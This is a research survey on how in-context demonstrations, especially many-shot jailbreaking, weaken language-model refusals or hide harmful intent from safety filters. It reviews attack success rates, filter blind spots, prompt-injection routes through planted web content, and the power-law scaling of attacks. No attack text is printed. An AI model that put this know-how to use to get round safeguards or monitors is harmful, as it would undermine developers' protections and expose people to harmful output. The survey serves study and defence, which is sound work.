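# Concealing harmful intent through in-context demonstrations in language models

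## What are in-context demonstrations, and how can they hide harmful intent?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a prompt and produces a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Besides the latest question, the prompt usually includes the developer's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and the text of any attached documents. The context window limits the prompt's length, because it is the largest number of tokens the model can use at one time.

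An in-context demonstration, also called a shot, is an example of a request and a response included in the prompt. Language models tend to imitate such examples, so people use them to get a model to follow a format or pick up a small task. But if the examples show an assistant answering requests that the model was trained to refuse, they can weaken its refusal. Examples can also disguise the nature of a request. Researchers often don't distinguish between these two effects.

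### Learning from the prompt

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The paper compared three ways of giving the model a task. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, a one-shot prompt added a single demonstration, and a few-shot prompt contained as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100 in a window of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

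None of this changed the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When a model adopts a task or behaviour from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, this is called in-context learning. A demonstration affects the model only while it is in the prompt. Fine-tuning instead continues the training on new examples, usually thousands of them, and the resulting change to the weights persists.

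Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) formalize in-context demonstrations in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. The prompt is the sequence x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x, which contains k example inputs, each followed by its output, and then a new input x. The model has to supply the missing output y. In a translation task, each xᵢ might be an English sentence and each yᵢ its French version. The model draws its answer from P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x), whereas without the demonstrations it would draw from P(y | x). The influence of the demonstrations is the difference between these two distributions.

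"Learning" may be too strong a word for this. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model acquires a new task from the examples or recognises one it encountered in training. *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a 2025 textbook, describes few-shot demonstrations more modestly, as a pattern that maps inputs to outputs. That description is mostly enough for questions of safety, because a model that answers a forbidden question after reading some examples could often have answered it beforehand, and the examples changed whether it did.

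### Refusal, and where a safeguard can act

A language model is first trained on very large amounts of text, which gives it wide knowledge but doesn't reliably teach it to refuse harmful requests. Developers teach it to refuse in later training. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate responses and developers train the model to produce the kind that people rate well. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them properly.

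As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model not to reveal film endings. When a user asks how a thriller ends, the model apologises and offers to describe the first half.

Safeguards can also act outside the trained model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a safer model as a first line of defence and the monitoring around it as a second. An input filter, often a smaller model trained for the purpose, checks the prompt before the main model answers and could block a request for an ending. An output filter checks the reply and could withhold it if it gives the ending away. The report rates such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they use extra computing power and that some attacks get past them.

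A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Bengio and colleagues list several kinds, including priming a model with examples of compliance, writing requests in cipher or in languages that are rare in the training data, and breaking harmful tasks into innocuous pieces. They add that many leading models now resist most of these methods, but people continue to find new ones.

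### Weakened refusal and hidden intent

Suppose someone gives the film model a long written dialogue in which an assistant reveals one ending after another without objection, and then asks about the thriller. The dialogue and the final question are both openly about film endings, so any safeguard that reads the prompt has the information it needs to recognise the request. If the model answers, its refusal has weakened. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, use the term harmful-compliance demonstration for an example like those in the dialogue, where the assistant complies with a harmful request. In a benign-compliance demonstration, the assistant answers a harmless request, such as who directed the film.

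The examples could instead make the last request look like part of a permitted exercise, such as a lesson in plot structure, so that the safeguard does not detect a request for an ending. The model's ability to refuse may be intact, but nothing triggers it.

Only the second case is intent concealment, which means presenting a harmful task so that a safeguard does not recognise it as harmful. In the first case, the safeguard may still recognise the harm. This distinction between recognition and refusal also exists inside models. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction in a model's internal activity that tracks whether an instruction is harmful and another that tracks whether the model will refuse. Pushing the activity along the harmfulness direction could make models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it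 along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the judgement of harm. They also report that certain jailbreaks lower the refusal signal without reversing that judgement, as we would expect in the first case.

*SafeDepth*, a 2026 study of models that vary how much computation each token receives, offers similar evidence. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, separated harmful from harmless prompts at the sixteenth layer with a score of 0.946, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet in the paired cases the paper examines, a single decision at a later layer changed whether the outcome was safe, after the probe had identified the prompt as harmful.

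The other pattern exists too. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, took readings of harmfulness and refusal while a model processed three published jailbreaks:

| Type of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewriting of the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Disguise as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

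The middle row doesn't fit a simple explanation, because those prompts succeeded even though the refusal signal was active. None of the three attacks relied on demonstrations, so the table shows that both kinds of failure occur but leaves open which kind demonstrations cause. Chua and colleagues also found that signs of harm reappeared while the model was writing its answer, even where the prompt had suppressed them. A request to the film model that doesn't seem to ask for an ending may therefore still lead to a reply that plainly contains one, which is a good reason to have a safeguard at the output as well as the input.

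Safety filters show concealment more directly because their job is to recognize harmful requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested one such filter, Qwen3Guard, on inexplicitly worded harmful requests that a model had answered. The filter flagged 26% of them. The experimenters then left the text unchanged and shifted the filter's internal activity in the direction associated with more explicit wording. With a shift half as large as the average real difference between the two wordings, the filter flagged 91%. A random shift of the same size made almost no difference, but a direction derived entirely from harmless prompts raised the figure to 70%. The filter's verdict therefore depended more on a request's wording than on its purpose. The study notes that this result comes from one filter and one intervention.

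A safeguard that receives only the latest prompt can miss harmful intent that would be detectable from the whole conversation. *GLiGuard* describes a filter that examines each prompt by itself, and its 2026 error analysis includes prompts that are innocent alone but harmful in the context of the wider conversation. If a user's last message to the film model is just "and the next one?", a filter that receives only that message cannot determine what the user wants, but the model can infer it from the whole dialogue in its context window.

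Filters can still miss harmful intent when they see the whole input. *AgentHazard*, a 2026 benchmark, tested filters on harmful tasks for computer-use agents (AI systems that operate a computer), with each task divided into steps. No filter flagged more than 5% of the tasks from the first step alone, and the best flagged only 27% when it could read every step. Because the inputs were task steps rather than demonstrations, these results show how poorly filters can recognize harm across a long prompt, but not how much demonstrations add to the difficulty. *Beyond Routine Compliance*, a paper on training models to be more vigilant, gives other cases of hidden intent from 2026, including a deceptive goal that emerges over several turns and a visual layout that distracts from the request it spells out.

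The literature still has decent reasons to treat weakened refusal and concealment together. Both work through the prompt without changing the model's weights, and one prompt can do both, as the last row of the table suggests. The usual measurements also do not separate them. Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. Compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model does not refuse. The judge is the rule, classifier or model that decides whether a response counts as a refusal or as harmful. Some judges look for harmful content of any kind, a standard that *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) contrasts with asking whether the response answers the request. In each case the judge assesses the response, so if the film model gives away the ending, that counts against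 the model whether or not it recognized what it was doing.

### From few-shot prompts to long contexts

In 2020, few-shot prompting was a convenient way to get a task done without collecting a training set. By 2023, researchers were also using it to get around safety training. Wei and colleagues reported that a few demonstrations of harmful compliance could jailbreak models of the time, and that demonstrations of refusal could make models harder to jailbreak. The context window limited how many demonstrations a prompt could hold. At the start of 2023 it held about 4,000 tokens, roughly a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), and about a year later some windows held a million or more. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied an attack that longer windows made possible, which fills a prompt with hundreds of harmful-compliance demonstrations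 and grows more effective as their number rises. Anthropic, where most of the team worked, briefed other developers before publishing. More recent work, such as Dai and Patel's, uses mixtures of examples more to find out what models learn from the demonstrations than to improve the attack.

### Who controls the examples

The developer of a product often puts demonstrations into the prompt for ordinary reasons, but in an attack someone else has to supply them.

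The most obvious source of invented demonstrations is the user, who in the film example makes up earlier turns and presents them as part of the current conversation. Whether a user can do this depends on the product. Anil and colleagues noted in 2024 that the basic many-shot attack required access to the API, the interface through which other programs send requests to a model, because chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented history. The same model could therefore be hard to attack this way through a website but still vulnerable through the API.

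Anthropic's API still lets developers write assistant messages themselves. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the service by default keeps no memory of a conversation, so the developer's program sends the whole history with every request, and that history may include assistant messages the developer wrote. Writing these messages has legitimate uses, such as few-shot prompting. However, Anthropic's models after the Claude 4.5 generation reject a prefill, which is text the developer supplies as the beginning of the model's next reply. On some newer models, Anthropic also ties each block of the model's saved reasoning to the exact conversation that came before it. If a program alters an earlier message, the request may fail or the model may lose that reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. This check protects the reasoning but does not verify that every earlier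 assistant message is genuine.

The other possible author is a third party who never speaks to the model. Assistants read web pages, e-mails and files for their users, and that text enters the prompt. A user might ask the film model to tidy up a page of fan discussion without knowing that someone has planted a dialogue full of revealed endings in it. Security researchers call the general problem prompt injection. Anthropic advises developers to send a file that the user would not expect the model to trust only as a tool result, the part of a request reserved for material a tool has fetched, so that it stays separate from what the user and the assistant have said. The user's own request may be innocent, with the harmful intent belonging to someone outside the conversation, so a filter that checks only the user's messages will miss it.

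## How much do the choice and order of examples matter in ordinary tasks?

The writer of a prompt chooses which examples to include and how to order them. Most of the evidence on how much these choices matter comes from harmless tasks, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative and solving school mathematics problems. These tasks have right answers, so experimenters can keep the model and test questions fixed, change only the examples or their order, and measure the change in accuracy.

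### Early findings about order

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled sentences from SST-2, a collection of film-review excerpts, and then a new sentence to classify. They tried every order of the four examples. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely above chance, to 93.4%, close to the best results of the time.

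Fairly crude biases explained much of this. GPT-3 tended to repeat whichever label was most common among the examples or whichever came last. After three positive examples followed by one negative, it answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. This illustrates the recency effect, in which examples closer to the final request have more influence. To measure the bias, the team replaced the new sentence with a meaningless input such as "N/A". An unbiased model would split its probability evenly between the labels, but after one pair of examples GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. Rescaling the probabilities so that the meaningless input produced an even split raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

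In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of very different sizes. How well an order worked on one model did not predict how well it would work on another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on a GPT-2 model but 51.6% on the next size down, and the rankings of the 24 orders for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 correlated at only 0.05.

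Larger models were less sensitive to the order of examples on some tasks. For the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.6 points on SST-2 but 7.3 points on Subj, a task of separating subjective from objective sentences. The 2.7-billion-parameter version had a standard deviation of only 2.9 points on Subj, but its average accuracy was 49.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so a bad order could hardly lower it.

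### Do the labels have to be right?

A year later, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) studied the content of the examples instead of their order. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, they replaced the correct labels in 16 demonstrations with random ones and tested six models, each with two ways of scoring answers, on up to 26 datasets. Random labels lowered accuracy by 0 to 5 points in nearly every case. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

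Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example sentences with unrelated text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format, and that pairing each input with its correct label matters much less.

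*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) objected to the averaging. The paper fitted a line, y = β₀ + β₁s, to accuracy y against the percentage s of correct labels, and used the slope β₁ to measure how much correct labels matter. The average slope over 17 classification datasets was 0.309 in the paper's own set-up, so accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels. But the slopes for single datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The steepest was for a hate-speech dataset, on which GPT-J scored as much as 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. The flattest were mostly for tasks that the models could barely do, so they can mislead in the same way as GPT-3's apparent stability on Subj.

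Both results can be true, because an effect that is small on average can still be large on a few tasks. But the reply's argument is stronger for anyone interested in a particular task, because the average doesn't reliably predict the effect on that task.

Correct examples can also lower accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) flipped the sentiment of film-review sentences, for instance by adding a negation, and updated the labels so that every example was still correct. When the edited versions replaced all 32 demonstrations, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 96.4% to 56.9%. Replacing examples with neutral facts lowered accuracy much less, so disrupting the prompt does not by itself explain the drop. The long run of negated sentences may have led the model to expect a reversal where there was none.

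### Comparing choice with order

These studies left open whether the choice of examples matters more than their order. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Order Matters*. For each of eight datasets, they drew 10 sets of examples and ran each set in 10 random orders, scoring every combination on 500 test questions. Each prompt contained 8 to 28 examples. They tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano.

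Let aᵢⱼ be the accuracy with example set i in order j. These accuracies form a grid with a row for each set and a column for each order.

- Order sensitivity is the standard deviation along a row, averaged over the rows: (1/10) Σᵢ std(aᵢ,₁, …, aᵢ,₁₀).
- Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation down a column, averaged over the columns: (1/10) Σⱼ std(a₁,ⱼ, …, a₁₀,ⱼ).

The ratio r is selection sensitivity divided by order sensitivity, so a value above 1 means that the choice of examples matters more than their order. To put sets of different examples in "the same order", the team first sorted each set and then applied the same shuffle to all of them. They sorted classification examples by label and then alphabetically, and examples for the other tasks alphabetically.

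An invented case with two sets and two orders shows the calculation. For two numbers, the sample standard deviation is their difference divided by √2.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Standard deviation of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.028 |
| Set B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.028 |
| Standard deviation of the column | 0.042 | 0.014 | |

The rows and columns both average 0.028, so r equals 1. Yet both orders have a mean accuracy of 0.73, so neither is better in general. Order 2 helps set A and hurts set B, and this interaction counts towards both measures. The two sensitivities therefore overlap, and we can't add them as if they were separate sources of variation.

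In the real data, average selection sensitivity was 0.0225 and average order sensitivity was 0.0197, a difference of about 14%. On a test of 500 questions, 0.0197 amounts to roughly ten answers. Li and colleagues give sensitivities for seven of the eight datasets, leaving out MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU:

| Dataset | Task | Order sensitivity | Selection sensitivity | r |
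|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | News topics | 0.0273 | 0.0275 | 1.01 |
| DBPedia | Encyclopaedia categories | 0.0268 | 0.0308 | 1.15 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions | 0.0172 | 0.0206 | 1.20 |
| NYT Locations | Places in news | 0.0189 | 0.0216 | 1.14 |
| NYT Topics | News topics | 0.0229 | 0.0223 | 0.97 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.0139 | 0.0220 | 1.58 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.0168 | 0.0223 | 1.33 |

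The ratio of selection sensitivity to order sensitivity averages 1.09 for classification (including MMLU) and 1.46 for mathematics. It is higher in mathematics mainly because order matters less there, while selection sensitivity is about the same. This may be because the order effect comes partly from models' long-known tendency to repeat the last example's label, and worked solutions have no label to repeat.

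But the mathematics ratio is hard to interpret. Applying the same shuffle to two alphabetical lists of unrelated problems does not put them in the same order in any meaningful sense, so the column figures probably include order effects too. If they include the full effect of order, the choice of examples alone contributes only about 1.1 times as much variance as their order (1.46² − 1).

"Selection" here also means drawing a different random set of examples and using it for every test question. A developer can instead pick examples to suit each question, which can matter far more. Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, compared the two approaches on Llama-3.1-8B. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 46.4% with random examples and 66.3% with the examples most similar to each question.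 On CommonsenseQA, the same change raised accuracy by only about two points. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, found that on reasoning tasks the most similar examples did worse than examples chosen without regard to similarity, perhaps because two problems can look alike but need different methods.

Trial and error can find good orders. Li and colleagues sampled 128 orders, chose the one that did best on a separate set of questions, and used it on the test. In classification, the chosen order reached about 99% of the accuracy of the best sampled order. The gain was usually a few points but occasionally much larger. On DBPedia, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 32.6% over the orders and reached 63.7% with the chosen one. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, used a more elaborate search with 32 examples on Qwen2.5-7B. Compared with their static baseline, it raised accuracy from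 79.2% to 86.8% on Subj, where GPT-3 had been unstable five years earlier, but by only half a point on film reviews.

The good orders did not transfer between datasets. The best order for GSM8K gave an average accuracy of 14.5% on MATH, against 14.8% for a random order and 18.8% for the best order for MATH itself. The best order for MATH did not help on GSM8K either. The evidence is limited, because Li and colleagues tested only this pair of datasets and transferred only a list of positions in an alphabetical sequence. There was little reason to expect such a list to help. A meaningful principle, such as putting easy problems before hard ones, might still transfer.

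### Does sensitivity shrink as models grow?

Larger models are on average less sensitive to the order of examples, but there are exceptions. In the Qwen2.5 family, Li and colleagues measured an order sensitivity of 0.0223 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.0119 at 7 billion. In the Llama 3 family, the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, was the most sensitive, mainly because its results on DBPedia were erratic. Gemma-3-27B, the largest open model in the study, was steady on most datasets but had an order sensitivity of 0.053 on MMLU, well over twice that of any other model on that dataset.

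GPT-5 Nano had the lowest ratio, 0.85. Li and colleagues describe it as the most sensitive to order, but that is true only relative to its selection sensitivity, since three of the open models had higher order sensitivity in absolute terms. Because of cost, the study did not test the full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model.

Work from 2026 mostly supports the general trend. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that larger models within a family responded less to small changes in the prompt, and that models given even one demonstration were much steadier than models given none. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment with flipped reviews, the misleading examples barely affected the largest Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 models, but smaller models in both families lost accuracy.

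One reason may be that strong models need the examples less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that worked solutions no longer improved the mathematical reasoning of models such as Qwen2.5-72B, although they still helped older and weaker models. Earlier evaluations had suggested a benefit partly because of a scoring fault. The usual script took the last number in a response as the answer, but without examples the models often marked their answers differently, and the script misread them. The examples led the models to use a format the script could read. Once the team corrected the script, prompts without examples did as well or better in most cases.

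Cheng and colleagues mostly used eight examples or fewer, and results differ with longer prompts. When Chung and colleagues raised the number of worked geometry solutions from 16 to 128, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 66.2% to 73.1%. Replacing all the solutions with copies of a single one lowered accuracy by 2.5 points at 128 examples and had no effect at 16, so with enough examples the model was using their content.

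The effect of order also depended on the task. Across five random orders, the variation in accuracy stayed low in classification but grew with the number of examples in reasoning tasks. Chung and colleagues also compared a smooth sequence of topics with one that changed topic abruptly. With 16 geometry examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% on the smooth sequence and 72.7% on the abrupt one. With 128 examples, the gap shrank to 0.6 points in geometry but was still about three points in number theory. The geometry result fits poorly with the idea that order matters more as examples accumulate. Still, order alone could raise or lower the score of a model much stronger than GPT-3 by several points.

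### What a single prompt can show

Evaluators often test a model with one fixed set of examples in one order, so the score partly reflects that arbitrary choice. Suppose order alone gives the accuracy of each of two equally good models a standard deviation of 0.02, about the average Li and colleagues measured. If order affects the two models independently, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.02, or about 0.028, so a lead of three percentage points could easily be due to chance. Giving both models the same prompt doesn't solve this, because an order that works well for one may not work well for the other, as Lu and colleagues found.

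Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers, because some improve while others get worse. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reordered 12 demonstrations and found that the average margin in favour of the right answer did not change. But on half of the prompts, the margin moved by more than one nat, which changes the odds by a factor of at least 2.7. Some of the model's components responded more strongly to late examples, and others counteracted them. The model favoured whichever label came last when 24 of the counteracting components were disabled.

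In tasks with several steps, small instabilities can build up. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) tested this in web navigation, among other tasks, though it varied the order of answer options rather than examples. When the options were reordered, the steadiest model kept 88.8% of its average success at the first step but only 53.8% by the fifth. The paper recommends testing several orders instead of one.

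A better test uses several sets and orders of examples and reports the spread along with the mean. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) comes close, using 10 fixed sets of examples for each task and prompt length, though its standard deviations also include randomness in how the model generates answers. Even a careful average reflects both the examples and the model's prior knowledge. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, therefore use a benchmark that replaces facts with meaningless strings, so the right answer can come only from the examples.

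### Why these figures don't transfer to refusals

The case for testing several prompts applies equally to safety, but 0.02 and the other figures here should not be treated as estimates of how much examples affect refusal. In sentiment classification, reordering can change which label comes last. If every demonstration in a prompt shows the assistant complying, compliance comes last in any order, so a bias toward the most recent kind of response cannot explain a difference between orders. Prompts that mix different kinds of response are a closer parallel, and Dai and Patel found a recency effect on compliance with harmful requests in prompts that mixed harmful and benign demonstrations.

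Many of the experiments on ordinary tasks used base models, such as the GPT-3 that Min and colleagues tested, which have had no further training to follow instructions or refuse requests. A safety-trained model, by contrast, may refuse almost every harmful request regardless of the order of the examples. Its measured sensitivity to order would then be near zero, even if some prompts brought it closer to complying than others.

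Strong models have been found to make little use of worked mathematics examples. They could already solve the problems, so the examples had little to add. These models might still be influenced by examples of compliance, which could change their willingness to answer, something that accuracy on mathematics problems does not measure.

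## How does the number of harmful examples change a model's refusals?

In 2023, a few examples of compliance with harmful requests could overcome a leading model's refusals. Wei and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 81% against the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests. That model is now several generations old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. It also doesn't show whether more examples would have worked better, or whether a model that resists five examples would also resist several hundred. Anil and colleagues studied this a year later, once context windows were long enough to hold that many examples.

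### From 5 examples to 256

Anil and colleagues tested many-shot jailbreaking in three settings. In the first, the final request was for help with something malicious, such as weapons or disinformation. In the second, the model answered yes-or-no questions that assess traits such as psychopathy. In the third, the final question was harmless, and the attack succeeded if the model replied with an insult.

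Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released in 2023. On the tasks the team charted, the attack did not work at all with 5 demonstrations but worked consistently, though not necessarily every time, with 256. Claude 2.0 adopted the demonstrated behaviour almost completely on the personality questions and the insults. On the malicious requests, the share of harmful responses was still rising at the longest prompts tested, which had nearly 70,000 tokens.

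The team also compared Claude 2.0 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. Around 128 demonstrations were enough for all five models to adopt the harmful behaviour. But this comparison used only the personality questions, which take a "yes" or "no" answer. A wrong answer to a question about psychopathy doesn't help anyone cause harm, so 128 is not an estimate of how many examples would get these models to assist with a weapon. The comparison excluded Google's models because they did not provide the necessary probabilities.

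Another part of the team repeated the work on HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks, with separate code and slightly different design choices. Claude 2.0 was one of the most robust models on that benchmark, but many-shot jailbreaking succeeded against it more often than any other technique tested there, sometimes by a wide margin. This makes it less likely that the original results came from a coding error or a peculiarity of the first set of requests. The replication is weaker evidence about other models because it also used Claude 2.0.

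### The power law

Success rates are not very informative when an attack nearly always fails. If a model gives no harmful answers in 50 attempts with 4 demonstrations and none in 50 with 16, the extra demonstrations may have had no effect, or they may have made a harmful answer a hundred times more likely.

Anil and colleagues therefore also measured negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a certain answer. Lower values mean the answer is more likely. The experimenters do not have to wait for the model to produce the harmful answer. They supply its text and read off the probability that the model assigns to it, however small. They found that the average value followed a simple formula:

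−E[log P(harmful response | n demonstrations)] = C n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations, and E is an average over test requests and sets of demonstrations. With one demonstration, the value is C + K, so C sets the starting level. The exponent α determines how quickly the value falls as n grows, and K is the floor it approaches. When α is positive, the formula has no finite value at n = 0, so it cannot describe a prompt without demonstrations, although Anil and colleagues loosely describe the starting level as the zero-shot likelihood.

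A high floor, K, may reflect the variety of possible answers more than any remaining reluctance to answer. The measure tracks the probability of one particular wording, and a model that is willing to answer can usually do so in a huge number of ways. In the tests with longer answers, the measured values were in the hundreds, which corresponds to an extremely small probability for that wording but doesn't show that the model was almost certain to refuse. This problem largely disappears with yes-or-no questions.

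In an invented example with K = 0 and α = 0.5, the negative log-likelihood is C divided by the square root of n. The table compares a model with C = 20 to one with C = 40, and converts each negative log-likelihood into the probability of a single harmful answer.

| Demonstrations | Value if C = 20 | Probability | Value if C = 40 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 in 485 million | 40 | 1 in 235 quadrillion |
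| 4 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 20 | 1 in 485 million |
| 16 | 5 | 1 in 148 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 64 | 2.5 | 1 in 12 | 5 | 1 in 148 |
| 256 | 1.25 | 1 in 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 in 12 |

Between 4 and 16 demonstrations, the first model's negative log-likelihood halves, even though someone who sampled 50 answers at each length would probably see no harmful ones. The measure can therefore detect a change before any attack succeeds. When K is zero, plotting the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood against the logarithm of n gives a straight line with slope −α. Researchers can fit this line to short prompts and extend it to forecast results for longer ones, but the forecast depends on the line staying straight.

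The second model needs four times as many demonstrations to reach any value. Solving the formula for n shows that reaching a value L requires n = (C / (L − K))^(1/α), so doubling C multiplies n by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5. K doesn't affect this factor, though no number of demonstrations can bring the value below K.

Changing the exponent has a much larger effect. If α were 0.25 rather than 0.5, the first model would need 10,000 demonstrations instead of 100 to reach a value of 2. If α were zero, n^(−α) would equal 1 for every n, so the value would stay at C + K regardless of the number of demonstrations.

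So a safeguard that only raises C forces an attacker to use more examples but doesn't prevent the attack. That may be enough if the context window is short, but windows grew so quickly during 2023 that needing four times as many examples is a small obstacle. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training mostly raised C and did not lower α. Training aimed at the attack, which a later section covers, had a similar result.

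### Harmless tasks and larger models

Anil and colleagues found that the formula also describes results on six datasets unrelated to jailbreaks, including TriviaQA and tests of logic and common sense. They suggest that the pattern is a general property of in-context learning. If so, lowering α for harmful requests alone may be difficult, because the same ability lets models learn harmless tasks from examples.

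In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have larger exponents in the fitted formula, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. This is compatible with the finding that larger models are usually less sensitive to the order of examples, because a model can learn more from a set of examples while depending less on their order.

The size comparison is between models of the same family. It suggests that larger models would be more vulnerable if developers changed nothing else. Because developers also make other changes, size alone is a poor guide to how today's models compare with those of 2023.

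### Where success falls as prompts grow

Under the formula with a positive exponent, more demonstrations always make the harmful answer more likely. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found a less regular pattern. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They used 50 harmful requests, after discarding any that Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 or GPT-4o answered without demonstrations, and repeated each experiment with five random orders of the examples.

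In many of these tests, the success rate peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length. The early peak and fall were prominent when the instruction at the start of the prompt encouraged harmful behaviour. With an ordinary instruction, the attacks mostly failed until the late rise. The malicious instruction may have caused much of the early success, and its influence may have weakened as more text separated it from the final request, but Kim and colleagues did not establish this.

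Their results don't directly test the power law, since they measured success rates instead of negative log-likelihood. The results do show that we can't assume from a curve fitted to one group of models that success will keep rising with length on another.

Kim and colleagues also asked whether the number of examples matters or only the amount of text. They built sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful examples, each set long enough to fill the same window, so one prompt could contain 16 times as many examples as another of the same length. Success rose sharply near 131,000 tokens whichever set they used, and they concluded that context length was the main factor. They support this conclusion with experiments on harmless and meaningless text, which the next section covers.

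This comparison doesn't separate the number of examples from their length. If two prompts are equally long and one contains 16 times as many examples, those examples must be much shorter. A long answer may influence the model more than a short one, so the two prompts could have similar effects even if the number of examples matters. The sharp rise also came at the limit of what these models can process, where other kinds of failure are plausible.

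Dai and Patel separate the two factors better, at least for shorter prompts. They kept the total number of demonstrations fixed, at values from 4 to 128, changed how many were harmful, and capped the length of each demonstration. For three of their four models, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, which the amount of text alone cannot easily explain.

### Models after 2024

Some later models start from a much lower success rate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested four models before adding any defence of their own. They give these attack success rates for many-shot jailbreaking with 32 demonstrations:

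| Model | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 10.2% |

The label "32 demonstrations" is doubtful. When Chen and colleagues varied the number from 32 to 256, Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B's peaked at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations. Both maxima match the HarmBench figures in the table, which suggests that at least some of the table's figures come from prompts with more than 32 demonstrations. If the same is true of the figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, those models are more resistant than the label implies. Either way, the demonstrations added at most 10%, because models sometimes answer a harmful request without any.

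The success rate against Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 64 examples, another case in which adding more did not keep raising it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 responded weakly, but they became more vulnerable as the number of examples grew, with success rates reaching 10.7% and 12.1% at 256.

The difference between GPT-4o's 10% and the earlier result for GPT-4 is not evidence of progress, because one test used harmful requests and the other used personality questions. A model with a low rate against this attack may still be easy to jailbreak by other means. On AdvBench, a published attack that escalates gradually over a conversation succeeded against GPT-4o every time.

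Among ordinary released models, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B showed the least change in compliance. Dai and Patel tested it on 1,404 harmful requests, each with two samples of demonstrations. Its compliance rate stayed low from 4 demonstrations to 128, and changing the harmful share made little visible difference. With 32 or more demonstrations, however, their statistical test still found that compliance varied with the harmful share. Dai and Patel suggest that OpenAI trained the model to resist many harmful demonstrations, but this is a guess.

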